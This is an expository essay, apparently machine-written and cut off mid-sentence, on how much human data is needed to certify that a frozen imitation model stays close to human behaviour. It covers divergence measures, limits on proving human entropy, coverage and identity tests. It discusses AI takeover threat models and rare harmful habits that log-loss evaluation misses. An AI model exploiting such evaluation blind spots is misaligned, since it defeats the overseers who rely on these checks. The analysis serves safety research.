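# How much logged human behaviour it takes to certify a fixed imitation model

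## What a fidelity certificate claims and what a log contains

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. A developer collects records of people driving, answering customers or writing text, and trains a model to predict what they did next. The model can then act by sampling from its predictions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and text generation among the method's uses.

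A fidelity certificate applies to an imitation model whose training has ended. It is a claim, made with a given confidence, that the model's behaviour lies within a given distance of the behaviour of the people it copies. The question is how much recorded human behaviour is needed to support that claim.

### Why anyone would want a certificate

Part of the interest comes from AI safety. People almost never do catastrophic things, so a close enough copy of a person should almost never do them either. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this to the most extreme case, human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. A model that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from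 one. Cohen and Hutter expect advanced imitators to imitate well, and therefore not to do this.

One reply is that no human has taken control of humanity because none has been able to, which leaves open what people would do if they could. But even if we grant the claim about people, we still need to define what it means to imitate them well. An imitator can match people on nearly every ordinary action and still differ from them on one action in ten thousand, and whether that matters depends on the action. To show that a particular model is close enough, we need a way to measure its distance from people and a proof that this distance is within an acceptable limit.

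In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study an imitator that hands the decision back to the human when its leading models of the human disagree. They want events to unfold much as they would have if the human had been acting the whole time. They prove that, outside a small failure probability, an event that would have been very unlikely under the human stays unlikely under the imitator, though their bound shrinks much more slowly than the event's probability under the human. The proof depends on this deferral to the human and on the assumption that the true human policy is one of the models the imitator considers.

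A frozen model is trained and then deployed with no human to consult, and a certificate for it has to work under those conditions. Cohen and colleagues call formal results of this generality "unthinkable in the train-then-deploy paradigm", because a model's own actions can carry it into circumstances unlike its training data.

### Policies, logs and confidence

A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. The situation $h_t$ at step $t$ consists of all earlier observations and actions. Cohen and colleagues define it this way to avoid assuming that a person's choice depends only on the present moment. The drawback is that no situation ever comes up twice in a rich environment.

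We write $p(a \mid h)$ for the human policy and $q(a \mid h)$ for the imitator. An episode is one complete sequence of situations and actions, $T$ steps long. The log is a set of $N$ episodes that people produced independently under the same conditions, usually with one human action per situation. So the log may record that a driver braked at a certain moment, but not whether the same driver would have braked there 97 times in 100 or only 60.

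Now fix some distance $D(p,q)$. A certificate is a number $U$, computed from the log and the imitator, such that

$$\Pr\big(U \ge D(p,q)\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The probability is over the random draw of the $N$ episodes in the log, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, if someone collected 100 fresh logs and computed $U$ from each, $U$ would be too small for at most five of them on average. The inequality must hold for every human policy, or at least for every policy in a class specified in the certificate. If the distance cannot exceed 1, $U=1$ is always valid and needs no log, so the hard part is getting a small $U$ that is still valid.

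### Training an imitator and certifying one

Most theorems about imitation learning concern training, and it is easy to read more into them than they contain. Foster and colleagues study the standard method, which picks from a class $\Pi$ of policies the one that gives the logged actions the highest probability. They show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy satisfies

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

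where $D_H^2$ is a distance between whole episodes (squared Hellinger distance, defined below) and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. This is a forecast of how the training procedure will do, on the assumption that $\Pi$ contains the true human policy. That assumption has the name realizability.

The bound includes the term $\log|\Pi|$ because the same episodes are used to choose the model and to certify it. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion. Since this squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2, the bound is vacuous until the log contains about 11 billion episodes. Counting settings is a crude way to measure the size of a class, and Foster and colleagues have finer bounds for some infinite classes.

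Certification starts once the model is fixed, so the $\log|\Pi|$ term disappears, provided that the certifying episodes had no influence on the model. If they did, the check can fail completely. A model that has memorised the log and gives probability 1 to each recorded action scores perfectly on those episodes but may do anything elsewhere. The certifier therefore has to keep some episodes out of training. A milder problem arises when a developer uses the held-out episodes to pick the best of 1,000 finished candidates. The simplest repair is to test each candidate at a thousandth of the allowed error probability, 0.005% instead of 5%.

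The certifier knows far more about the imitator's policy than about the human's. They can compute the exact probability that the imitator takes any action in any situation, real or invented, and can sample from it as often as they like at the same junction. For the human, they have only $N$ episodes. This difference determines which distances between the two policies they can estimate.

### Four ways to measure the distance

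Suppose that at some junction people wait with probability 0.99 and pull out with probability 0.01, while the imitator waits with probability 0.95 and pulls out with probability 0.05. Four distances are commonly used to compare two policies, and two of them change value when the order of the policies is reversed.

| Distance | Formula | Value at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_a \lvert p(a)-q(a)\rvert$ | 0.04 |
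| Squared Hellinger | $\sum_a \big(\sqrt{p(a)}-\sqrt{q(a)}\big)^2$ | 0.0157 |
| KL divergence, human first | $\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ | 0.0247 |
| KL divergence, imitator first | $\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$ | 0.0413 |
| Chi-squared, human first | $\sum_a \frac{(p(a)-q(a))^2}{q(a)}$ | 0.0337 |
| Chi-squared, imitator first | $\sum_a \frac{(q(a)-p(a))^2}{p(a)}$ | 0.162 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event, which makes it the easiest measure to interpret. Someone who sees one action and guesses which policy produced it can make two kinds of error, and blind guessing gives error rates that sum to 1. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that total variation is also exactly the amount by which the best possible test lowers that sum. At the junction, the best test lowers it only to 0.96, so one action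 is very weak evidence of which policy produced it.

Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities. Foster and colleagues prefer it to KL for their training bound because it stays bounded even when the logarithm of a probability does not.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Chi-squared distance gives much more weight to large ratios. With the imitator as the first argument, it equals the variance, over human actions, of the density ratio $q/p$. At the junction, that ratio is 5 for pulling out and 0.96 for waiting.

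*Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (2016) sets out that, in any one direction, squared Hellinger is at most KL and KL is at most chi-squared, so a small chi-squared distance guarantees a small KL. But *$f$-divergence Inequalities* (2015) notes that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily large KL. For example, an imitator that never pulled out would be only 0.01 from the human in total variation, but its human-first KL would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something the human does.

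The direction of KL matters a good deal for safety. If people in the example never pulled out and the imitator did so 1% of the time, the imitator-first KL would be infinite, but the human-first KL would be about 0.01 nats, which looks harmless. Cohen and colleagues bound the imitator-first version because, when it is finite, the imitator cannot cause any event that the human never would, though the reverse is possible. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) makes the same point about reward-seeking agents kept near an imitator by a penalty, and proves that a limit on total variation protects badly even when the imitator is perfect.

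The log does not contain enough information to calculate the protective direction. That calculation needs the human's probability for actions the imitator chose, and *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that nobody can calculate this without access to the human policy. The same paper treats the human-first KL as computable from demonstrations. This slightly overstates what demonstrations provide, because the log gives the imitator's average score on human actions but not how much of that score comes from people's own variability.

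### From single steps to whole episodes

What people care about is usually the outcome of an episode (a crash, say), so the distance has to cover episodes. KL makes this simple. The probability of an episode under the human is a product of two kinds of factor: the human's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each observation given what came before. Under the imitator the action factors change and the environment factors stay the same. In the ratio of the two products the environment cancels:

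$$\frac{P_p(\text{episode})}{P_q(\text{episode})} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(a_t\mid h_t)}{q(a_t\mid h_t)} .$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over human episodes gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_p\,\|\,P_q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

The KL between whole episodes is the sum of the KLs at single steps, averaged over the situations that humans reach. Estimating it doesn't require a model of the environment, and the log is already a sample of those situations.

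The cancellation requires the environment to respond to the action and not to who took it, a property that Cohen and colleagues call fairness. This condition fails if other drivers recognise a driverless car and cut in front of it. It also fails if people act on something that the log leaves out. For example, drivers brake when they hear a siren, so in a log that doesn't record sound, braking is correlated with ambulances in a way that it would not be for an imitator that cannot hear.

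Pinsker's inequality turns the sum into a statement about events. In the form that *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution of a Reversible Markov Chain* (2018) gives, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. So for every event $A$ that an episode might contain,

$$|P_p(A)-P_q(A)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_p\,\|\,P_q)} .$$

"Every event" includes events in situations that the imitator got into by itself and that no human would have entered.

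An imitator with an average error of 0.0001 nats per step over 1,000-step episodes has an episode KL of 0.1, so total variation is at most $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22. That per-step error is about the same as pulling out 1.15% of the time where people do so 1% of the time. The bound is useful because it sums the KL over the episode before applying Pinsker's inequality. Applying Pinsker at each step gives 0.007, and summing that over 1,000 steps gives 7, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The imitator in the table has an error of 0.0247 nats, so about four such junctions would bring its episode KL to 0.1.

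A bound of 0.22 is too loose to give much reassurance about catastrophes, but a somewhat tighter bound holds for events that humans never cause. We can sort all episodes into those that contain the event and those that do not. Sorting outcomes into groups never increases KL, and if the imitator causes the event with probability $b$, the KL between the human and imitator distributions over these two groups is $-\log(1-b)$. Hence $b \le 1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, which for a KL of 0.1 is 0.095. Bounding $b$ at one in a million this way requires an episode KL of about one millionth of a nat, or a billionth of a nat per step.

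### Which situations count

People who ask for fidelity "in the relevant situations" can mean at least three things, and the log bears on them very unequally.

- Situations that humans reach. The log samples these directly, and the chain rule needs no others.
- Situations that the imitator reaches. Anyone can produce these by running the model, but no human action comes attached to them. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, describe how even a small error can take an imitator to a state outside the demonstrations, where it errs more. An episode bound limits how often this happens: with a KL of 0.1, the imitator enters territory that humans never enter in at most 9.5% of episodes. It puts no limit on how the imitator behaves after that.
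- Rare dangerous situations. Suppose that one human episode in 100,000 contains a child running into the road, and that the imitator gives the human's response, braking, a probability of only 1%. If people always brake, this costs 4.6 nats when it happens, but only 0.000046 nats in the average over episodes, which barely dents a budget of 0.1. A log of 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no such child. Larger logs help with this one danger and leave others: *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* points to developers of self-driving cars, who keep meeting unprecedented road conditions in spite of enormous datasets. The situation in Cohen and Hutter's argument, a person with total control over humanity, is one that no human has ever been in, so there is no record of it to collect.

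## Proofs about log-likelihood: what an average score leaves open

Developers routinely compute a number that looks like a fidelity certificate. They take the episodes that they kept out of training, work out minus the log probability that the imitator gives to the human's actions in each one, and average over episodes. This is the held-out log-loss. With enough episodes it settles at

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-\log q(x)\big] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

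where $x$ is an episode, $q(x)$ is the product of the imitator's probabilities for the actions in it, and $H(p)$ is the human's entropy. Entropy is the log-loss that a perfect copy of the human would still incur, because people vary. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) accordingly describes KL as the gap between the log-loss and its lowest achievable value. A certificate needs the gap, and the held-out episodes supply only the total.

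At the junction from the previous section, people wait 99% of the time and the imitator waits 95% of the time. The imitator's log-loss there is 0.081 nats, of which 0.056 is human entropy and 0.025 is the imitator's error, measured as KL divergence. Now suppose that people are not random. They pull out exactly when there is a gap in the traffic, which happens 1% of the time, and the imitator ignores the traffic. Its log-loss is still 0.081 nats, but the human entropy is now zero, so all of the loss is error.

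### How much entropy a log can prove

The total is fairly easy to measure. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give the standard interval: if the loss on any single episode lies between 0 and $F$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true log-loss is within

$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the held-out average. An imitator whose probability for any action never drops below $e^{-5}$ (about 0.7%) has $F = 5{,}000$ nats on a 1,000-step episode. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence the interval is then plus or minus 68 nats. In practice losses vary much less than the worst case allows, and the error is usually far smaller.

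Entropy is never negative when the actions are discrete, so an upper limit on the log-loss is also an upper limit on KL. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as the motivation for using log-loss in practice. But the limit is nearly worthless as a certificate. If people's choices carry 1,000 nats of entropy per episode, the limit is 1,000 nats even for a perfect copy, while the useful values in the previous section were around 0.1. To lower the limit, the certifier has to prove that human entropy is high.

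McAllester and Stratos prove that this is not possible for high-entropy behaviour, at least without assumptions. They consider any rule that takes $N$ samples and returns a lower bound on entropy. The rule must be distribution-free, which means that it has to be correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ whatever the true distribution is. They also restrict it to repetition counts: it may use how many outcomes occurred once, how many occurred twice, and so on, but not which outcomes they were. For $N\ge 50$ and any $k\ge 2$, the bound that such a rule returns is at most

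$$\ln(2kN^2)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta-1.01/k$. For a million episodes, 95% confidence and $k=100$, this means that on at least 94% of logs the rule can't prove more than 33 nats of entropy. Doubling the log adds 1.4 nats. Proving 1,000 nats would take about $10^{216}$ episodes.

The proof constructs a low-entropy impostor. It keeps the $kN^2$ most probable outcomes unchanged and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another $kN^2$ outcomes. The impostor therefore has at most $2kN^2$ outcomes, so its entropy is at most $\ln(2kN^2)$. The impostor and the original differ visibly only in how often the rare outcomes repeat. Each rare outcome has a probability of at most $1/(kN^2)$, and $N$ samples contain about $N^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair matches is at most about $1/(2k)$. This is the birthday paradox, in which matches become likely only when the number of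 samples approaches the square root of the number of possibilities. With no repeats among the rare outcomes, the two distributions produce the same repetition counts with the same probabilities. The rule must return a small number for the impostor to be right about it, so it must return a small number for the original as well.

McAllester and Stratos note at the end of their paper that a much better model than any we have might be able to predict human behaviour that looks random. A lower bound on entropy would therefore amount to a proof that no such superintelligent predictor exists, and they find it unsurprising that samples can't provide that proof.

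### A human with hidden scripts

A companion example shows that lifting the restriction to repetition counts doesn't help. Without it, a certifier for an imitator can also use exactly which episodes occurred and the imitator's probability for each.

Let the imitator choose uniformly among $K$ possible episodes. (Think of an episode as a page of text, so that the environment adds no randomness of its own.) The human also chooses uniformly, but only from a secret list of $m$ scripts, which we pick at random from the $K$. On any script the human's probability is $1/m$ and the imitator's is $1/K$, so

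$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{\text{scripts}}\frac1m\ln\frac{1/m}{1/K}=\ln\frac{K}{m}.$$

With $K=e^{1000}$, $m=10^{14}$ and $N=10^6$, the KL is $1000-32.2$, or about 968 nats. The chance that the log contains any repeated script is at most $N^2/(2m)$, or 0.5%. Without a repeat, the log consists of a million different episodes picked at random from the $K$, exactly as if the imitator had generated it. The held-out log-loss is 1,000 nats in either case.

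A certificate has to be valid for this human whatever the list contains, so at 95% confidence it must return at least 968 nats on 95% of the logs that such humans produce. If the human instead behaves exactly like the imitator, the probability that the certificate returns any given output changes by at most half a percentage point. So even for a perfect imitator, whose true KL is zero, any valid certificate returns 968 nats or more at least 94.5% of the time.

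More data helps very slowly. With $10^8$ episodes, this human would produce about 50 repeated pairs, which would reveal the difference from the model. A human with $10^{18}$ scripts would still go undetected, even though their KL is only 9 nats lower. The next section covers how many samples a test needs when repeats do occur.

Ruling out the hidden-scripts human requires an assumption about the human policy, and the certificate is then only as reliable as that assumption. The assumption seems reasonable, because people don't write by choosing from a list of $10^{14}$ memorised pages, although a computer program that expands a 47-bit random seed into a long text does something close to it. *Dimension-Free Empirical Entropy Estimation* (2021) gives an example of what a mild assumption makes possible. It assumes a limit on the moments of the distribution, which restricts how much probability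 can lie in the tail, and derives entropy bounds that anyone can compute from the data. These bounds work best on small samples from distributions that concentrate most of their probability on a few outcomes, whereas long human episodes spread theirs over many.

Estimates without a guarantee can still be good. McAllester and Stratos tested estimators on pairs of correlated 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, whose mutual information (the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of the other) can be calculated exactly. They estimated it as the difference between two log-losses of fitted models and got 104.18 nats, close to the true value of 106.29. Six methods designed to give lower bounds produced estimates between 4.85 and 62 nats. So a good model's log-loss can be close to the true entropy. But apart from sampling noise, log-loss is never below the true entropy, and a certificate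 needs a lower bound. Comparing the imitator with a rival model can therefore show that an imitator is bad, but certifying a good one requires the assumptions discussed in a later section.

### Small losses and bad habits

Even if we knew the human entropy and could subtract it to get the KL, we would still have to ask what a small KL rules out.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, report an argument that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a model $g$ with an excellent log-loss and a terrible model $b$ that outputs white noise. Build a mixture that uses $g$ with probability 1% and $b$ with probability 99%. Since the mixture's probability for any $x$ is at least $0.01\,g(x)$,

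$$-\ln\big[0.01\,g(x)+0.99\,b(x)\big]\;\le\;-\ln g(x)+\ln 100 .$$

The mixture produces noise 99% of the time, and its log-loss is worse by at most $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats. Theis and colleagues compare this with the gaps between different models' scores on 32-by-32-pixel images, which can be thousands of nats. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies the same construction to text, with a model that outputs only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise writes normally.

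The mixture's KL of 4.61 nats is 46 times the previous section's budget of 0.1. Over a 1,000-step episode, however, that comes to only 0.0046 nats per step, so people who report log-loss per step and look only at the first two decimals can miss it.

The extra loss also falls mostly on the first few actions of an episode, where testers may not look. The mixture picks its component once, at the start of an episode, so each human action in the record is evidence about which component would have produced it. Suppose $g$ gives each human action a probability of 0.5 and the noise gives it 0.01. The mixture's extra loss is then 3.5 nats on the first action, 1.05 on the second and 0.04 on the third. After three human actions, the odds favour $g$ by more than 1,000 to 1, and the mixture predicts almost as well as $g$ from then on. A tester who gave it half-finished human episodes and checked the next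 action would find nothing wrong, but running it from the start would quickly expose the problem. Theis and colleagues make a related point in the model's favour. They note that in tasks such as filling in missing pixels, where most of the image is given, the mixture works about as well as $g$ alone.

A habit that shows up in 99% of episodes is easy to catch by other means. Rarer ones are harder, and log-loss is even less sensitive to them. Let the imitator behave exactly like the human in a fraction $1-a$ of episodes, and in the remaining fraction $a$ do something that no human ever does. On every human episode $q(x)=(1-a)\,p(x)$, so

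$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-\ln(1-a).$$

For $a=0.001$ this is 0.001 nats per episode. Suppose the log-loss of single episodes has a standard deviation of 50 nats, which is modest for episodes that average 1,000 nats. With 10,000 held-out episodes, the standard error of the average is $50/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.5$ nats, 500 times the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 nats would take 2.5 billion episodes, even if the human entropy were already known. By contrast, the habit would appear about ten times in 10,000 runs of the imitator, though someone would have to recognise it. A separate section covers counting rare events in this way.

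This kind of habit can also arise in ordinary training. The log-loss for an action grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so training pushes a model away from ruling out anything a person might do. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) argues that language models hedge by putting a little probability on words that don't fit the context. Theis and colleagues show the same effect in a toy case. They fit a single bell curve to data with several separate clusters, and the fit with the lowest KL covers all the clusters but also puts a lot of probability on the empty space between them. If an imitator gives 0.1% probability to non-human actions at every step, this adds only 0.001 nats per step to its log-loss, yet 63% of its 1,000-step episodes contain at least one such action. Most of these actions will be harmless, like an odd word in an email, but the log-loss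 would be the same if they were harmful.

### KL bounds and density-ratio bounds

The previous section showed that if the KL is $c$, the imitator takes an act that humans never take with probability at most $1-e^{-c}$. The imitator with the bad habit reaches this limit, since its KL is $c=-\ln(1-a)$ and so $1-e^{-c}=a$. No argument from KL alone can therefore improve the bound. The bound is also weak at realistic precision, because an uncertainty of 0.5 nats in the KL allows the imitator to misbehave in up to 39% of episodes.

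The KL limits how often the imitator takes very rare human acts about as weakly as it limits acts humans never take. If people do something in one episode in a million and the KL is 0.1, the imitator could do it in 9.5% of episodes, about 95,000 times as often.

Safety arguments really call for a bound on the density ratio. Suppose that $q(x)\le C\,p(x)$ for every possible episode. Then for any event $E$, adding up over the episodes in it gives

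$$q(E)=\sum_{x\in E}q(x)\;\le\;C\sum_{x\in E}p(x)=C\,p(E).$$

With $C=2$, something that people do once in a million episodes happens at most twice in a million under the imitator, and the imitator never does anything that people never do. The argument from human harmlessness needs a bound of this kind. The bound is hard to meet because the ratios at single steps multiply: a ratio of at most 1.001 at each of 1,000 steps gives $C=2.72$ for the episode, and the imitator at the junction has a ratio of 5 at the single step where it pulls out.

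Samples alone can't establish any finite $C$. In a rich environment, there are many sets $E$ of episodes that the imitator sometimes produces and that the human produces with probability at most $1/(100N)$, since most individual episodes are far rarer than that. The log misses any given $E$ of this kind with probability at least 99%. Suppose a second human acts like the first but never does $E$. Their logs have the same distribution as the first human's logs that miss $E$. For the second human the ratio on $E$ is infinite, so a valid certificate at 95% confidence must return infinity on at least 95% of their logs. It must therefore return infinity on at least $0.99\times0.95$, or 94%, of the first human's logs, even when the imitator is a perfect copy of the first human.

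The same argument rules out a finite certificate for the imitator-first KL, the protective direction from the previous section. McAllester and Stratos also prove that no distribution-free lower bound on this KL can reliably exceed $\ln N$ for someone who knows the first distribution completely but has only $N$ samples from the second. A certifier is in this position when the imitator comes first, and for a million episodes the limit is 13.8 nats. In the proof, they replace the true human with one who acts like the imitator with probability $1/N$ in each episode and like the true human otherwise. The KL to this replacement is at most $\ln N$, and there is at least a one-in-four chance that a log of $N$ episodes contains none in which the replacement acts like the imitator.

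### Coverage

As an average, KL can hide a lot about how the ratio $p/q$ varies between episodes. *The Coverage Principle* replaces the average with a tail probability. For a threshold $M$, the coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_M(p\,\|\,q)=\Pr_{x\sim p}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\ge M\right],$$

the share of human episodes to which the imitator gives less than about $1/M$ of the human's probability. Despite the name, a low value is good. Chen and colleagues show that it is at most $\mathrm{KL}/\ln(M/e)$, so a KL of 0.1 guarantees that no more than 2.8% of human episodes have a ratio of 100 or more.

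Chen and colleagues care about the coverage profile because of best-of-$M$ sampling, in which a language model produces $M$ answers and a scorer keeps the best one. If a good answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the model, 16 attempts will probably all miss it. They prove that a good coverage profile is enough for best-of-$M$ to succeed, up to a logarithmic factor in the number of attempts. Conversely, they prove that for any model with poor coverage, there is some task on which the method falls short.

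In their experiment, log-loss and best-of-$M$ success moved in opposite directions. They trained a small transformer to find paths through graphs with eight intermediate layers of four nodes each. Two of the layers offered a choice between two usable nodes, so every graph had four valid paths, and a programmed demonstrator always took one of them. In 90% of the graphs, the demonstrator followed a parity rule, choosing odd-numbered nodes in odd layers and even-numbered nodes in even layers. In the other 10%, it followed the opposite rule. The graph contained enough information to determine which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn. The researchers had written the demonstrator, so they could compute the KL exactly.

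The KL fell throughout training. Coverage and the chance that at least one of many attempts matched the demonstrator both improved at first and then got worse. For a large number of attempts, the checkpoint with the lowest KL was not the best one.

A simplified example with only two candidate paths shows why. The model can't tell the two types of graph apart, so on every graph it takes the majority rule's path with probability $s$. At $s=0.5$ its log-loss is 0.69 nats, and ten attempts include the right path 99.9% of the time. At $s=0.9$, which minimises log-loss, the loss drops to 0.33 nats, but ten attempts include the right path only 96.5% of the time, because each attempt has just a 10% chance on the minority graphs.

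*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports a similar result outside a toy setting. When Meta's language model Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned on mathematics problems with the usual log-loss objective, more passes through the training data lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct.

This counts less against log-loss as a measure of fidelity than it might seem. In the two-path example, the average total variation distance from the demonstrator is 0.5 at $s=0.5$ and 0.18 at $s=0.9$, so the model with the lower log-loss is the closer copy. It does worse only on tasks where one success in ten tries is enough, and a deployed imitator usually acts once. For certification, it is more worrying that the closer copy takes the wrong path 90% of the time on one graph in ten, despite its better average score.

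Coverage measures what the imitator leaves out, but not what it adds. For the imitator that misbehaves in 0.1% of episodes, the ratio $p/q$ is 1.001 on every human episode, so the coverage profile is zero at every threshold above that. Even for the mixture with 99% noise, the ratio of the good component's probability to the mixture's never exceeds 100. Like KL, the coverage profile depends on the human's probabilities, so held-out episodes don't determine it.

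### Ranking and training with log-loss

Most of these problems come from reading log-loss as an absolute distance. When a developer compares two imitators on the same human episodes, the unknown entropy drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log q_1]-\mathbb{E}_p[-\log q_2]=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_1)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_2).$$

Gao and Sun build a statistical method on this cancellation in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025). They note that direct estimates of each model's KL are heavily biased and have an intractable error distribution, but the estimated difference between two models' KLs converges at the ordinary $1/\sqrt N$ rate and has a usable confidence interval. The interval is only valid asymptotically, as the review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) points out, so its coverage on a small test set is approximate.

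Comparing two imitators on the same episodes also cancels much of the noise. If they are identical except that one has the 0.1% habit, their losses differ by the same 0.001 nats on every human episode, so a single held-out episode is enough to rank them correctly. Using absolute scores would have required billions of episodes. Real candidates differ in many other ways, so the difference between their losses varies from episode to episode, but usually much less than the losses themselves.

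The ranking is still by human-first KL, so an imitator that does something catastrophic in one episode in a thousand, but predicts ordinary actions better by 0.01 nats per episode, ranks above one that never does it. For choosing between checkpoints, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament. It compares each candidate with each rival and counts the held-out answers to which the rival gives at least $M$ times the candidate's probability. It then selects the candidate whose highest count against any rival is smallest. In the graph experiment, this picked better checkpoints for best-of-$M$ than KL did. Like coverage, the tournament can miss behaviour that the imitator adds to what humans do.

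There is also a good case for log-loss as a training objective. The human policy minimises it over all possible models, so a model can't lower its loss in the long run by differing from the human. The results on repeated attempts don't conflict with this. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives a training objective for success within a given number of attempts, and with one attempt it reduces to ordinary log-loss.

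*The Coverage Principle* gives a stronger defence: training on log-loss can work even when the resulting KL is very large. If people take an action once in 100,000 episodes, a log of 10,000 episodes may not contain it. The model that best fits such a log gives the action zero probability, which makes its KL infinite, yet it fails to cover only 0.001% of human episodes. The general theorem is that, with high probability, the model with the highest likelihood on the training log has a good coverage profile. The bound does not depend explicitly on episode length or on the largest density ratio, both of which can inflate KL.

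In a second graph experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the number of intermediate layers from 8 to 24 and included a 5% share of graphs whose rule was too hard to learn. The final KL grew in proportion to path length, while coverage stayed about the same. When a model guesses at every fork on a hard graph, each extra fork adds $\ln 2$ nats to its loss, although the model was already failing on that graph. Complete failure on 5% of graphs contributes at most 0.05 to total variation, however long the paths get, so KL can overstate a model's distance from the data as well as fail to reveal a habit.

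Like the training bound in the previous section, the main theorem assumes realizability. It also assumes that the model exactly maximises the likelihood. Chen and colleagues show that plain stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method used in practice instead of exact maximisation, can have worse coverage on long episodes even for a simple class of models, and that rescaling its steps fixes this. A certifier who receives a frozen network cannot check either assumption from the held-out episodes.

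## Theorems on sample size when the same situation recurs

The human with hidden scripts goes undetected because nothing in the log repeats. Certification is much easier when the same situation recurs many times. Suppose thousands of support agents have answered the same customer question, each by picking one of $K=10{,}000$ stock replies. An imitator picks from the same list. The certifier knows the imitator's probability $q_i$ for every reply and has $N$ independent human choices. We know fairly precisely how large $N$ has to be in this case, without assuming anything about the human policy.

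### Counting matches

An identity test uses samples to tell whether an unknown distribution equals a known one or is at least $\varepsilon$ away from it. The idea is easiest to see when the imitator picks all replies equally often. Two human choices then match with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2=\frac1K+\sum_i\Big(p_i-\frac1K\Big)^2 .$$

If the total variation distance is at least $\varepsilon$, the last sum is at least $4\varepsilon^2/K$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So people who differ from the imitator produce more matches than people who don't.

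A log of 10,000 choices contains about 50 million pairs. If the human policy is also uniform, we expect 5,000 matches, with a standard deviation of about 71. If it is 0.1 away from uniform, we expect at least 5,200, an excess of nearly three standard deviations. In general the excess grows like $N^2\varepsilon^2/K$ and the standard deviation only like $N/\sqrt K$, so the excess becomes detectable once $N$ reaches about $\sqrt K/\varepsilon^2$. This rate is optimal up to a constant factor, as Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*. In a log of 10,000 choices each reply appears only once on average, which is far too few times to estimate any single $p_i$.

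Real imitators prefer some replies to others, so the certifier compares the number of times $N_i$ that people chose reply $i$ with the number $Nq_i$ that the imitator predicts:

$$Z=\sum_i\frac{(N_i-Nq_i)^2-N_i}{Nq_i}.$$

Subtracting $N_i$ removes the part of the squared difference that random sampling produces even for a perfect copy. On average, $Z$ is $N$ times the human-first chi-squared distance, which is at least $4\varepsilon^2$ when the total variation is at least $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 choices and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $Z$ averages at least 400 for a far policy. For a perfect copy, it averages zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2K}$, or 141.

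Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, add a step for replies that the imitator gives almost no probability. Dividing by a tiny $q_i$ would let a single choice of such a reply dominate the sum, so they leave these replies out of the main part of the statistic and reject the imitator early if people choose them too often.

### Why a certificate needs a tolerant test

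If an imitator passes this test, the certifier can set $U=\varepsilon$, because the test rejects, with the stated confidence, whenever the human policy is more than $\varepsilon$ away from the imitator. Repeating a test that is right two-thirds of the time and taking a majority vote can raise its success rate to 95%. However, the test is guaranteed to accept an imitator only if it copies the human policy exactly, and no trained network does.

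A test that counts matches can easily reject a good imitator. Suppose the imitator chooses uniformly among the replies, and people do too, except that 1% of the time they give one favourite reply. The total variation distance is only 0.01, but the favourite reply doubles the chance that two choices match, so we expect 10,000 matches. A policy ten times as distant can produce only 5,200, so no threshold on the number of matches accepts the near copy and rejects the distant one.

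A tolerant test must accept whenever the distance is at most $\varepsilon_1$ and reject whenever it is at least $\varepsilon_2$. Canonne and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, any such test needs at least

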